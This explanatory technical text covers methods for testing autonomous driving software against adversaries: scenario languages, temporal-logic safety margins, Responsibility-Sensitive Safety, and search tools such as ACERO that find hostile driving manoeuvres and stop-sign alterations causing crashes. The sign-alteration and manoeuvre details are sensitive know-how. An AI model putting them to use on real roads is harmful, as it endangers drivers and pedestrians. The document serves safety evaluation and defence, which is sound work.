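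The last line of the program can mislead an evaluator. Scenic discards every run that violates a requirement, so the results will include only runs in which the car reached a junction. If an adversary made the car stop halfway and stay there, the results would not show it. Scenic's default requirements can also remove important cases. One requires every object to be visible from the tested car, so an evaluator interested in vehicles hidden behind a corner has to switch it off.

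Requirements can also be soft. The line `require[0.8] distance to npc < 15`, an example from Ito and Azumi, requires another road user to be within 15 m with a probability of at least 80%. They measured how much such constraints help produce dangerous encounters at a blind junction. An encounter counted as an edge case if the two vehicles crossed the same point less than 2 seconds apart or came within 3 seconds of a predicted collision. With vehicles placed at random along the approach, 10 of 25 runs were edge cases. When the program placed them near the junction and released them as the tested car approached, 20 of 25 were, and the average time to find one fell from 260 to 110 seconds. The vehicles in the constrained runs also drove faster, averaging 11.5 m/s instead of 7.5 m/s, so better placement may not explain the whole difference.

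The 80% figure measures how well the program targets dangerous situations, not how often Autoware would encounter them on a road. The range of 8 to 20 m in the example doesn't come from measurements of real traffic either. Evaluators have to fit such ranges to data to get a realistic probability. If they want to know what an adversary could achieve, they may instead replace the random choice with a search.

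Scenic is also useful after a failure. An evaluator can write the failed scene as a program with fixed values, then vary one feature at a time or add a little noise to all of them to see whether the failure persists. If the detector fails on a stop sign only when the sign is tilted exactly 7.3 degrees, an adversary will struggle to exploit this on a real road, but if it fails at any tilt between 5 and 10 degrees, the adversary doesn't need to be precise.

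### OpenSCENARIO and RoadLogic

The car industry has its own standard, OpenSCENARIO, which comes in two forms that share little besides the name. The XML form sets out step by step what each road user does and what triggers it, and a simulator can execute it directly. The DSL (domain-specific language) form is declarative, meaning that it states what should happen but leaves open how. In Bartocci and colleagues' example of overtaking, one car starts 10 to 20 m behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, gets ahead, and ends up 5 to 10 m in front in the same lane. The scenario specifies no speeds or steering angles.

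Scenic lies between the two forms. Its users write behaviours as instructions, as in XML, but can add conditions on the result, as in the DSL. Unlike either, it was built around probability distributions from the start. Ito and Azumi chose it for this reason and because they find it easier to read and learn.

A declarative scenario is useful only if a tool can find motions that satisfy it. Commercial tools do this, and Bartocci and colleagues present RoadLogic as the first open-source one. It works in five steps:

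1. RoadLogic translates the scenario into an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by conditions. The overtaking car can leave the first stage, for instance, only once it is to the left of the other car.
2. It turns the automaton into a planning problem on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. Additional rules forbid collisions and impossible speeds.
3. A logic solver searches for a plan that passes through all the stages in order.
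4. A motion planner drives simulated cars through the waypoints of the plan, taking account of how cars accelerate and steer.
5. A monitor checks the resulting trace against the automaton. If the trace doesn't match, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tested seven scenarios, mostly variations on overtaking, and generated ten simulations of each. All 70 simulations satisfied their specifications, and most scenarios took minutes to generate. But the simulations of any one scenario were very similar, because the solver tends to change only the last step of its previous plan. Drawing the starting distances and other parameters at random made the simulations much more varied, but some no longer matched the scenario and others ran out of time. RoadLogic so far handles only part of the language, few vehicles, and motorway-like roads without junctions. It also plans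 waypoints for every car in the scene, so these experiments tested the scenarios rather than an independent ADS.

A manoeuvre can satisfy a formal specification without being what its writers intended. RoadLogic, for example, produced an "overtaking" manoeuvre in which the slower car changed lanes and ended up behind the other. This met every condition, so the researchers had to add that the slower car must keep its lane. Safety properties can have the same flaw, and an adversary benefits from any behaviour that is dangerous but satisfies the property as written.

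### Scenario programs drafted by language models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. For *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 scenario descriptions from crash statistics, UN vehicle regulations and a public driving benchmark. With a plain prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced no Scenic programs that ran. Chat2Scenic has the model write the program piece by piece, first the map and weather, then the road layout, the tested car, the other road users and the final conditions. For each piece, it gives the model similar examples from a library and the code written so far. With this help, 94 of the 123 programs ran.

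A program that runs may still describe the wrong situation. Human evaluators gave the 94 programs an average score of 76% for agreement with their descriptions, which makes the overall accuracy 58%. The method from *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which generates the whole program at once, reached 11% on the same test with the same model. Chat2Scenic's programs scored 96% for weather and time of day, but only 58% for the objects in the scene, including the moving ones. Errors in the objects matter most, because the danger in a scenario usually comes from the movements of other road users. Newer language models may do better, but somebody still has to compare each program with its description.

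*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) gives the language model a smaller task. The model reads a crash report and sketch and fills in a form with a largely fixed vocabulary, such as "T-intersection", "turn left" or "rainy". Ordinary software then uses templates to convert the form into a Scenic program. The model filled in the weather and road layout without errors and the vehicles' movements with 98% accuracy. These figures aren't comparable with Chat2Scenic's 58%, because choosing from a list is much easier than writing code.

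The fixed vocabulary limits the conditions that the templates can describe. They turn "daytime" into 12 noon and "nighttime" into 10 p.m., so low sun shining into the camera never occurs. Crash reports are also a poor source of deliberate attacks because they will rarely contain any.

### Temporal logic and the margin

The evaluator needs a rule for judging the trace. Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. It combines simple comparisons, such as *d* ≥ 0 (the car hasn't crossed the stop line), using "and", "or", "not" and three operators that refer to time.

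Each condition also has a margin, which says how far the trace is from violating it. The margin of *d* ≥ 0 at a given moment is simply *d*. For "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" the larger. The rules for time follow the same idea:

| Condition | When it holds | Its margin |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds at every moment | The lowest margin of φ over the period |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some moment | The highest margin of φ over the period |
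| φ until ψ | ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds up to then | For each moment, take the smaller of ψ's margin then and φ's lowest margin so far; the result is the highest of these |

Each operator can also have a time limit, as in "eventually, within 60 seconds, the car has crossed the junction".

Suppose the car approaches the stop sign at 15 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react after recognising the sign, and then brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m while reacting and 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m while braking, so it needs 27 m to stop. The property requires *d* ≥ 0 throughout the approach. If the car recognises the sign 30 m before the line, it stops 3 m short, and the margin is +3 m. If an alteration delays recognition until 25 m, the car crosses the line at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2 m beyond it, so the margin is −2 m.

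A true-or-false verdict would not distinguish the second car from one that never brakes, or recognition at 30 m from recognition at 60 m, although an adversary who has cut the distance from 60 m to 30 m is close to success. Search tools use the margin to measure progress towards a successful attack. The margin can also help diagnose a failure. Fremont and colleagues plotted it against the time of day for a neural network that steers taxiing aircraft, and found that the system performed poorly at certain hours.

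However, the margin depends on how the evaluator writes the property. An ADS designed for comfort that recognises the sign at 30 m will brake more gently and stop right at the line. Its margin is then close to zero, even though it recognised the sign with distance to spare. Recording the distance at recognition minus 27 m may be a better way to measure the effect of an altered sign.

Units can distort the margin too. The property "*d* ≥ 0 until *v* ≤ 0.1" means that the car stays behind the line until it has practically stopped. For the car that stops 3 m short, the distance contributes 3 and the speed contributes 0.1. The calculation takes the smaller number, so the margin is only 0.1, even though one number is in metres and the other in metres per second. Evaluators can rescale the quantities first, but they must choose how to weigh a metre against a metre per second, and that choice affects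 which attacks look most promising.

### Why "no collision" is not enough

The most obvious safety property is that the car never collides with anything, but a car that stays parked satisfies it almost perfectly. Evaluators who count only collisions will therefore favour a protection that stops the car at the slightest doubt, even when the adversary's goal is to make it stop needlessly.

Ito and Azumi's experiment shows how much a collision count can leave out. When Autoware received the positions of hidden road users, 30 of the 50 runs ended without a collision, but in 28 of those the car came within 3 seconds of a predicted collision. The other two match the number of runs that timed out before the car reached its destination. The researchers suggest that the additional information made the car too cautious.

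An evaluator can add a second property, for instance that the car crosses the junction within a minute, and a third, that it doesn't stop on a clear road. These properties can conflict. The car should wait for a pedestrian who has fallen over, even if it then misses the one-minute limit. Fremont and colleagues recommend "rulebooks", which rank properties by importance, so that a good result on a minor rule can't make up for a violation of a major one.

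Some collisions can't be avoided, however many properties are added. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into the car, it has no room to move away. The only way to rule this out is to keep the car off such roads, which the paper describes as staying in the parking lot.

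### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving technology company Mobileye proposed instead that a car must never cause a collision and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others, though it needn't avoid every collision. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses this requirement in formulas based on five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

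For the first rule, RSS defines a safe distance between a car and the one in front:

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *vρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*v* + *αρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car has a response time *ρ*, during which it may accelerate by up to *α*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops.

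If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula gives 27 m, the same as the stop-sign calculation. If the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during its response time, the distance rises to 29.9 m, which would leave a margin of only about 0.1 m for the car that recognised the sign at 30 m. If both cars are moving at 15 m/s, the rear car doesn't accelerate, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², then 12.9 m is enough.

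When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS also requires the car to brake at a rate of at least *b* once its response time has passed, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that follows this rule can't hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. A program can check the rule on a trace, which makes it a usable safety property. The ADS can also apply it to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers the distinctive feature of RSS to be that it breaks the general goal of safety down into concrete conditions that can be checked. But a parked car also satisfies the rule, so evaluators need a separate property for progress.

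The guarantee depends on the parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. A high value of *B* covers more cases but leads to timid driving, and an infinite one would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values, but an adversary has no reason to respect them. If a hostile driver in the last example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 11.25 m. The rear car needs 27 m, so the gap of 12.9 m is almost 3 m too short, and the rear car crashes even though it followed the rules. A hostile driver can also repeatedly move into the safe distance and force the car to brake, without any collision.

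*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the criticism of RSS that matters most under adversarial conditions. It points out that RSS needs correct measurements and some knowledge of the physical situation, but road surfaces, brakes and slopes vary widely. If the road is icy and the car in the stop-sign example can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs about 61 m to stop instead of 27 m. A car that always assumed ice would be too slow to be useful, but if it assumed dry roads, the guarantee would be false in winter. The paper adds that a change in the environment can put cars in an unsafe situation even when all of them have followed the rules.

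*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules as motion equations without formalising them logically, so nobody can derive what follows from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* has since partly answered this objection with a formal model and a proof for cars that follow one another, but not for sideways movement. RSS also assigns responsibility according to what each driver did after the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) takes delays into account and finds that this moment can differ between the two cars, and that it isn't obvious that such a moment always exists.

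An adversary who attacks the sensors can make the formula give a wrong result without breaking any of its assumptions about driving. If a false signal makes the car in front appear 20 m away when it is really 10 m away, the distance is calculated to be safe and the automated car doesn't brake.

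## How do tools search for a successful attack?

A program can look for an attack once the adversary, the vehicle, its surroundings and the safety property are in a form a computer can use. For each disturbance *x* in the allowed set *X*, a simulation produces a trace with a margin, *ρ(x)*. Falsification means finding an *x* in *X* for which *ρ(x)* < 0. Most tools treat this as a minimisation problem, looking for lower and lower margins until they find a negative one.

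A disturbance with a negative margin is a counterexample, at least in the simulator, but finding only positive margins doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. If the lowest margin after a thousand simulations is +4 m, the true minimum could be 4 m, or it could be far below zero for a disturbance that nobody tried.

### One search, step by step

Suppose the adversary may tilt the stop sign by up to 15 degrees and cover up to 20% of its face. The car travels at 15 m/s and needs 27 m to stop after recognising the sign, so the margin is the recognition distance minus 27 m. The numbers in this table are invented.

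| Round | Tilt | Face covered | Recognition distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 5% | 58 m | +31 m |
| 1 | 10° | 5% | 49 m | +22 m |
| 1 | 0° | 15% | 44 m | +17 m |
| 2 | 0° | 20% | 41 m | +14 m |
| 2 | 10° | 15% | 34 m | +7 m |
| 3 | 14° | 15% | 31 m | +4 m |
| 3 | 10° | 20% | 25 m | −2 m |

In each round, the tool proposes some alterations, simulates the car's approach, scores the traces and uses the scores to choose the next proposals. In round 1, tilting and covering each lower the margin. In round 2, the tool combines them, which lowers the margin more than covering alone. In round 3, it starts from that combination and increases the tilt and the covering in turn. The last alteration makes the car stop 2 m beyond the line.

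This took seven simulations, whereas trying every combination of whole degrees and whole percentages would have taken 336. PARAPET describes a sign with five parameters. Trying every combination of 20 values for each would take 3.2 million simulations, or about six years at one minute per simulation.

If the tool had received only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", the first six results would have looked identical. But searching for changes that reduce the margin can also fail. The tool may reach an alteration that doesn't defeat the detector and that any small change would make less effective, even though a very different alteration would succeed. Tools therefore usually repeat the search from several starting points.

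### Which search method suits which problem?

If the whole simulation is differentiable, a program can calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the margin. It uses the chain rule to trace the margin back through the car's motion, its commands and the camera images to the disturbance. A single calculation gives the best direction in which to change thousands of parameters at once, such as the colours of every point in a printed patch. However, real driving software contains thresholds and separate programs that block this calculation.

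The margin itself causes a further difficulty. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, so the gradient reflects only the worst moment and ignores all the others. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replace the minimum of several values *v*ⱼ with a smooth approximation:

−*ζ* log Σ exp(−*v*ⱼ/*ζ*), with *ζ* = 0.1

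Zeng and colleagues search for traffic that satisfies a specification of an attack. Their search approximates the minimum with a value that is never above the exact one, so when the approximate margin is positive, the exact margin is too. For two values of 0.1, for example, the exact minimum is 0.1 and the approximation is about 0.03.

Bayesian optimisation needs no gradients and suits simulations that take minutes each. The tool fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict a margin *μ(x)*, with uncertainty *σ(x)*, for every untried disturbance. It might next simulate the disturbance with the lowest *μ(x)* − 2*σ(x)*. Under this rule, a disturbance with a predicted margin of +9 m and an uncertainty of 6 m scores −3, so the tool simulates it before one with +6 m and 1 m, which scores +4. The method works best with few parameters. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving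 Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues describe an earlier tool that used Bayesian optimisation against collision avoidance systems, with an attacker who could choose only when, how long and how hard to brake.

Some attacks are long sequences of actions. A hostile driver who makes ten decisions with five options each has almost ten million sequences to choose from. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current state, by rewarding it for causing failures. Adaptive stress testing uses this approach to find the most likely failure, which is the sequence with the highest Σ log *p*(*x*ₖ) among those that end in a violation, where *p*(*x*ₖ) is the probability of the disturbance at step *k*. This makes sense for sensor noise or careless pedestrians, but an adversary picks unlikely disturbances on purpose. For an adversary,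 an evaluator could replace the probability with a measure of cost or conspicuousness.

A policy trained to maximise reward may keep repeating its single best attack. *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) uses generative flow networks to produce more varied attacks. These networks learn to generate attacks with probability proportional to their reward, so the second-best attack still appears often. Training them was difficult because most manoeuvres cause no failure and so receive no reward, and much of the project went into working around this.

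A tool that can move other cars freely may also find crashes that would never occur in real traffic. Learned traffic generators reduce this problem. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic, for example, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until plausible paths for all the cars remain. A tool can steer this process towards dangerous situations, but when Zeng and colleagues tried this, each further step pulled the cars back towards normal driving. They now edit the finished paths instead. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few hostile drivers, so a search that stays close to them will probably miss some of what an adversary could do.

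### ACERO's search for hostile manoeuvres

Song and colleagues' own tool, ACERO, searches for ways of driving that make a nearby car violate a safety property. The adversary knows which software the victim's car runs and can measure its speed and relative position. They look for a manoeuvre in a simulator, then repeat it on the road. The search works as follows:

1. ACERO divides the area that the attacking car can reach next into a grid and picks a random position in each cell.
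2. It tries the throttle, brake and steering command for each position, records the victim's margin and rewinds the simulation.
3. It discards commands that break a constraint and carries out the remaining one with the lowest margin. If several are equal, it chooses the one that brings the cars closest together.
4. It records how the cars' relative position changed and next tries only cells in that direction.

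ACERO repeats these steps until the margin is negative. If it reaches its command limit first, it starts again with new positions and speeds. Rewinding takes most of the time, because ACERO has to restart the simulator and replay every earlier command. If it only moved the cars back, old camera frames would remain in the driving software's memory.

For properties about collisions, the margin is the time to collision minus the time the victim needs to brake. When the victim is following another car, the time subtracted also includes a reaction time. If the victim is 20 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. If it needs 3 seconds to react and stop, the margin is +1 second. A violation therefore means a crash has become likely, and ACERO counts actual crashes separately.

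ACERO imposes seven formal constraints on the attacking car to rule out ramming and other attacks that would endanger the attacker or make the culprit obvious. The car must obey traffic signals and signs, and keep to the correct side of the road. It must not crash, and it must keep a safe distance both when following another car and when changing lanes. It must not brake and accelerate at once, or use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. When Song and colleagues switched the constraints off for additional tests of two properties, the attacking car and the victim crashed into each other 51 times.

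An attack that meets these constraints looks innocent but may still be illegal, because a court could find that someone who rehearsed such a manoeuvre drove dangerously. The constraints also exclude attacks that a more reckless adversary would use, such as braking as hard as possible in front of the victim.

Song and colleagues tested openpilot and Autoware in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Openpilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise, so it isn't an ADS. For each property, they ran 500 tests with only the road users the property requires and another 500 with additional traffic and varied weather.

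| Safety property | System | Violations, minimal traffic | Violations, more traffic and varied weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 63 | 38 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 40 | 78 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 8 | 6 |
| Respond to cars cutting in | Autoware | 42 | 15 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 9 | 13 |
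| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 17 | 12 |

ACERO found 341 violations in 7,000 tests, or 4.9%. The rate was 11% for openpilot and 2.4% for Autoware, but ACERO tested them against different properties, so these rates don't show which is safer. In 73% of the violations, the victim hit another vehicle, a person or an object. The rest were less serious. For example, openpilot left its lane 63 times in minimal traffic, and only six of those ended in a collision.

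Many of the attacks were similar, so Song and colleagues sorted them into 28 groups by the shape of the attacking car's path and looked for causes in the driving logs. In 13 groups, the attacking car had blocked the victim's view. In one case, it hid a bend for about a second, and openpilot, which uses only a short history of camera frames, drove straight on into a wall. Ten groups involved errors in perception or prediction. Autoware, for instance, transferred the attacking car's predicted path to a parked police car, predicted that the police car would turn away, and drove into it. The other five involved errors in planning.

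The attacks often failed when conditions changed. Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each group in 14 kinds of weather, and on average it worked in 37% of them against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. When they added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands to imitate a human driver, about a quarter of the attempts still succeeded. Automatic emergency braking, which neither system had in the simulator, would prevent some of the crashes. The 341 violations therefore overstate the number of reliable attacks, although an adversary who can try again on another day may accept a success rate of one in four.

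To check whether the margin helps, they also ran 700 tests in which the attacking car obeyed the constraints but received no guidance. These produced 16 violations, or 2.3% (the paper prints 1.4%), compared with 5.1% for the guided search under the same conditions. But the guided tests took much longer because of the rewinding. With openpilot, one guided test took as long as about 20 unguided ones, so an unguided search might have found more violations per hour. With Autoware, which is slow to start, a guided test took less than twice as long as an unguided one, so guidance looks more worthwhile.

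### Could the tested car have avoided the crash?

ACERO's constraints limit how the attacker drives. They don't show that a better driver in the victim's place would have escaped, although Song and colleagues argue that a careful human would have remembered the hidden bend. An adversary who wants to cause a crash won't care whether it was avoidable, but developers will, because they have nothing to fix if it wasn't.

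Zeng and colleagues use temporal logic to limit the search to attacks that the tested car could avoid. Each clause of a specification has an owner, the only road user whose path it may change, and a list of the other road users it may refer to. In one example, the car in front attacks by braking suddenly. Its main clause requires it to brake at more than 3.5 m/s² for a second, so that the tested car would hit the attacker if it carried on as before. The attack counts as visible from the start of the first 0.4 seconds of continuous braking at more than 2 m/s². To allow for reaction time, the tested car must keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after that start, and its own clauses apply only from then on. If the program can't find a path that avoids a collision from that point, it rejects the scenario.

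The program first finds an attack on a tested car that hasn't reacted, then keeps that attack unchanged while it searches for the tested car's response. Many earlier generators optimised both cars together, so the requirement that the tested car stay safe could move the attacker away and cancel the attack.

Zeng and colleagues made 400 attempts to turn scenes from two public collections of traffic data, nuScenes and CommonRoad, into attacks. Of the results, 284 (71%) passed validity checks by separate programs, compared with 57% for the best method that used hand-tuned weights. In all 284 valid scenarios, the tested car could have avoided the attacker by braking in its lane at no more than 2 m/s². The share of valid results fell to 1% when clauses could move cars not assigned to them. It was 66% when the program worked out the attack and the response together, but in 41% of the cut-in attempts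 the attacker would have hit a car that hadn't reacted.

They then tested two learned planners, which received the positions of other road users directly instead of using cameras. In the original nuScenes scenes, Flow Planner failed 2% of the time and Diffusion Planner practically never. In the edited scenes, the failure rates were 17% and 6%. A stricter specification, which required a more severe attack, raised Flow Planner's failure rate in braking scenarios from 13% to 42%. These percentages depend on the severity the evaluator chose as well as the quality of the planner, so they are comparable only between planners that faced the same scenarios. The tests are demanding, but a planner can pass them. Because the attacks don't adapt to the planner under test, a search aimed at one particular planner might find something worse.

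Language models can draft such specifications from a written description. Across six models, 152 of 698 attempts produced valid scenarios when the models drafted specifications, compared with 100 of 698 when they wrote scoring code. However, the comparison Zeng and colleagues had fixed in advance showed a difference of only 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +14.

Another way to assign responsibility is to put a reference driver in the tested car's place and blame the car only if that driver would have avoided the crash. The car would be blamed more often if the reference were an alert driver who brakes perfectly than if it were an average driver.

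### Four end-to-end autopilots at a critical distance

In some situations, an evaluator can calculate where failures are most likely instead of searching for them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest and the Carla Leaderboard*. Their method, critical configuration testing (CCTest), focuses on the moment when a car must decide whether to wait or go.

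CCTest calculates how much distance a car needs to proceed safely, then tests distances around that limit. For example, if a car waiting at a yield sign needs 4 seconds to clear the junction and another approaches on the main road at 6 m/s, the waiting car can safely go when the other is at least 24 m away. When the roads merge, the approaching car also needs room to brake behind the car that has pulled out, so its braking distance is added. The car pulling out must have enough space to stop behind any vehicle ahead. CCTest assumes that the approaching car drives at the speed limit and that the vehicle ahead is stationary. The tested car always has a safe option, so a collision points to a failure in the driving software.

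Li and colleagues tested four open-source end-to-end autopilots (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) in merging, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. They ran each test five times because the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation. All four autopilots had safety problems, including collisions, traffic violations, unintended route changes and leaving the road. Their top speeds were only 14 to 23 km/h, which may have hidden faults that appear at higher speeds.

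InterFuser has a separate safety module that adjusts its planned speed, but it still often made bad decisions in borderline cases. In one set of merging tests, it was moving at 4 m/s with at least 40 m of free road ahead. When the approaching car was 5 m from the merge, InterFuser nearly always waited, and 3 of 65 runs ended in a collision. At 7.5 m, it pulled out without leaving the other car enough room to brake, and 64 of 65 runs ended in a collision. At 10 m, it merged safely every time. When InterFuser started from a standstill, five runs of the same test produced a safe merge, a safe wait, and collisions in which either InterFuser hit the other car or the other car hit it.

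Some collisions are harder to attribute because the approaching car also drove under an autopilot. A few times, that car ran into InterFuser well after a successful merge. Li and colleagues call test A more critical than test B if a safe response to A guarantees that a safe response to B exists. One weakness of this definition is that an autopilot that passes A may still fail B. For example, InterFuser sometimes crashed with 240 m of free road ahead, even though it had merged safely with much less.

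The developers of all four autopilots had previously reported scores from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits one vehicle and finishes the route scores 60, more than the 50 it would get for stopping safely halfway. Li and colleagues also point out that five of the benchmark's ten types of hazard involve others breaking rules or abnormal conditions, and that the benchmark doesn't check whether the tested car could have avoided the resulting crashes.

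### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no successful attack, how much this suggests the car is safe depends on the search's budget, its method and the space searched.

With additional traffic, ACERO made Autoware mishandle a stationary obstacle in 6 of 500 tests, or 1.2%. If every test has an independent 1.2% chance of success, an evaluator who ran only 100 tests would have about a 30% chance (0.988¹⁰⁰) of finding no violations. The 1.2% is the success rate of ACERO's searches, and estimating the risk on a road from it requires further assumptions.

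The search method determines which attacks a tool can find. AV-Fuzzer, an earlier tool, finds only 7 of ACERO's 28 groups of attacks, because it gives the attacking car broad instructions such as "change lane" and can't steer it within a lane. A search can also miss attacks if its tests are too widely spaced. An evaluator who had tested InterFuser's merging only at 5 m and 10 m would have seen 3 collisions in 130 runs and missed that a crash was almost certain in between.

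A tool can only find attacks within its search space. ACERO's constraints rule out the hardest braking, and it uses only one attacking car. Zeng and colleagues started from a US government list of 37 types of situation that precede crashes. Their data and method could represent 16 of these, and they produced valid scenarios for 11, though only one each for four of those. Finding no planner failures in the remaining types would therefore not be evidence of how the planner handles them.

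An unsuccessful search is more convincing when engineers can explain why it failed. ACERO never made Autoware enter a forbidden area in 1,000 tests. Song and colleagues attribute this to how Autoware plans its route, which it does before departure and changes only if it receives a new destination. This explanation would not apply to a version that changes its route during the trip.

Evaluators can also check the search tool by planting a weakness and seeing whether the tool finds it. A weakness that ACERO found in Autoware would make a good test. Autoware has a setting that makes it slow down for obstacles, but the default value of zero turns this off. After Song and colleagues changed the value to 3, the car withstood an exact replay of the attack. They would have to run the search again on the corrected software to learn whether a slightly different manoeuvre would still work.

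## How does a probabilistic model become an evaluation tool?

A search guided by the margin relies on a simulator that provides the exact positions of the car, the sign and the stop line. On a real road, the driving software has only sensor readings, from which it must infer whether someone has altered a sign. Simulated results can also be uncertain, because the same altered sign may cause the car to fail in one run but not in the next, or the car may miss the sign for a reason unrelated to the alteration. Generative programs let evaluators account for both kinds of uncertainty in their calculations.

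### Generative programs and conditioning

A generative program makes random choices as it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible outcomes. The Scenic program for the badly parked car is one example. The smaller program below uses invented numbers to describe a single camera frame on the approach to a stop sign.

```
attack = flip(0.01)          # 1% of signs are altered
if attack:
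    disagree = flip(0.60)    # the two detectors disagree in 60% of attacked frames
else:
    disagree = flip(0.05)    # and in 5% of other frames
```

Each `flip` comes out true with the stated probability. Conditioning means keeping only the runs that match an observation. Suppose the car's two detectors disagree about whether there is a stop sign. In 100,000 runs of the program, about 1,000 contain an attack, and the detectors disagree in 600 of those. They also disagree in 4,950 of the 99,000 runs without an attack. So 600 of the 5,550 runs with a disagreement contain an attack, or about 11%. Observing the disagreement raises the probability of an attack from 1% (the prior) to about 11% (the posterior).

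This method threw away 94% of the runs. With a more precise observation, such as a detector score of 0.8317, almost no run would match. Languages such as Gen can instead weight each run by how well it fits the observation. Molina-Markham and colleagues give Gen as an example of a language for writing their models.

For a program this small, Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. A disagreement is 12 times as common in attacked frames as in others (60% ÷ 5%), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 12, from 1:99 to 12:99.

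### When nobody knows how common attacks are

If only 0.1% of signs are altered, the same disagreement raises the probability of an attack to 1.2%. This probability depends heavily on the prior, which engineers can't estimate from past records because an adversary chooses when and where to attack.

Engineers can at least work out which priors would change the decision. Suppose they consider a missed attack 100 times as bad as a needless alert. The car should then raise an alert whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 101. After one disagreement, the probability exceeds that threshold if the prior is above about 1 in 1,200. Engineers then need only judge whether attacks are more common than 1 in 1,200, which is easier than estimating the rate. The factor of 100 is also open to dispute.

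Another approach is to set the alert threshold using ordinary data alone. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) does this for a simulated fleet that serves real taxi demand from San Francisco, where some vehicles report false positions. It scores the trustworthiness of each reported position and sets the threshold at the 25th percentile of the scores that honest vehicles would get. A quarter of honest scores fall below this threshold, so one low score is weak evidence of a false report. This approach controls the false alarm rate without a prior, but it doesn't give the probability that an alarm is genuine.

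An evaluator can test a protection without knowing the prior probability of an attack by placing an altered road sign in the simulation and measuring how often the protection fails. The prior is needed to estimate the overall risk on the road, and for the protection itself to detect whether an attack is under way.

The 60% in the program is also uncertain. Engineers can measure how often the detectors disagree in ordinary traffic, but how often they disagree on attacked frames depends on what the adversary does. If an alteration fools both detectors, they agree, and the program lowers the probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.4% even though the attack has succeeded.

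### Successive frames

A car records many frames as it approaches a sign. If the frames were independent, a second disagreement would raise the probability of an attack from 11% to 59%, and a third would raise it to 95%. With a prior of 0.1%, it would take four disagreements to reach 95%, so the choice of prior would matter little after a few disagreements.

But successive frames aren't independent. Low sun or a dirty lens that confuses one detector now will probably still confuse it a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after one disagreement, the detectors disagree again in the next frame 90% of the time if the sign is altered and 80% of the time if it isn't. Each further disagreement then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.125. After ten disagreements in a row, the probability of an attack is 26%, whereas a program that treated the frames as independent would calculate it as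 above 99.999%.

A better program would include a random choice for glare or dirt that lasts for the whole approach. Engineers need data from many separate approaches to set its probabilities, because ten thousand frames from one sunny afternoon may cover only a few lighting conditions.

### MITRE's probabilistic trust models

Molina-Markham and colleagues combine generative programs into what they call a probabilistic trust model. It typically has four parts:

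| Part | What it states | In the stop-sign study |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial model | How likely each disturbance is, how it probably affects the observations, and what the adversary knows and can do | An adversary who knows the parameters of one detector and alters the sign in advance |
| Protection model | What the protection assumes, and how it checks or changes the observations | The two detectors normally agree to a certain degree, and signs appear where the map shows them |
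| Trust inference model | How to infer valid behaviour from observations that may be corrupted | Whether the car will recognise the sign in time or the protection will raise an alert in time |
| Assurance metrics | How effective a disturbance is, and how hard it is to find | A score for each alteration, and the number of attempts needed |

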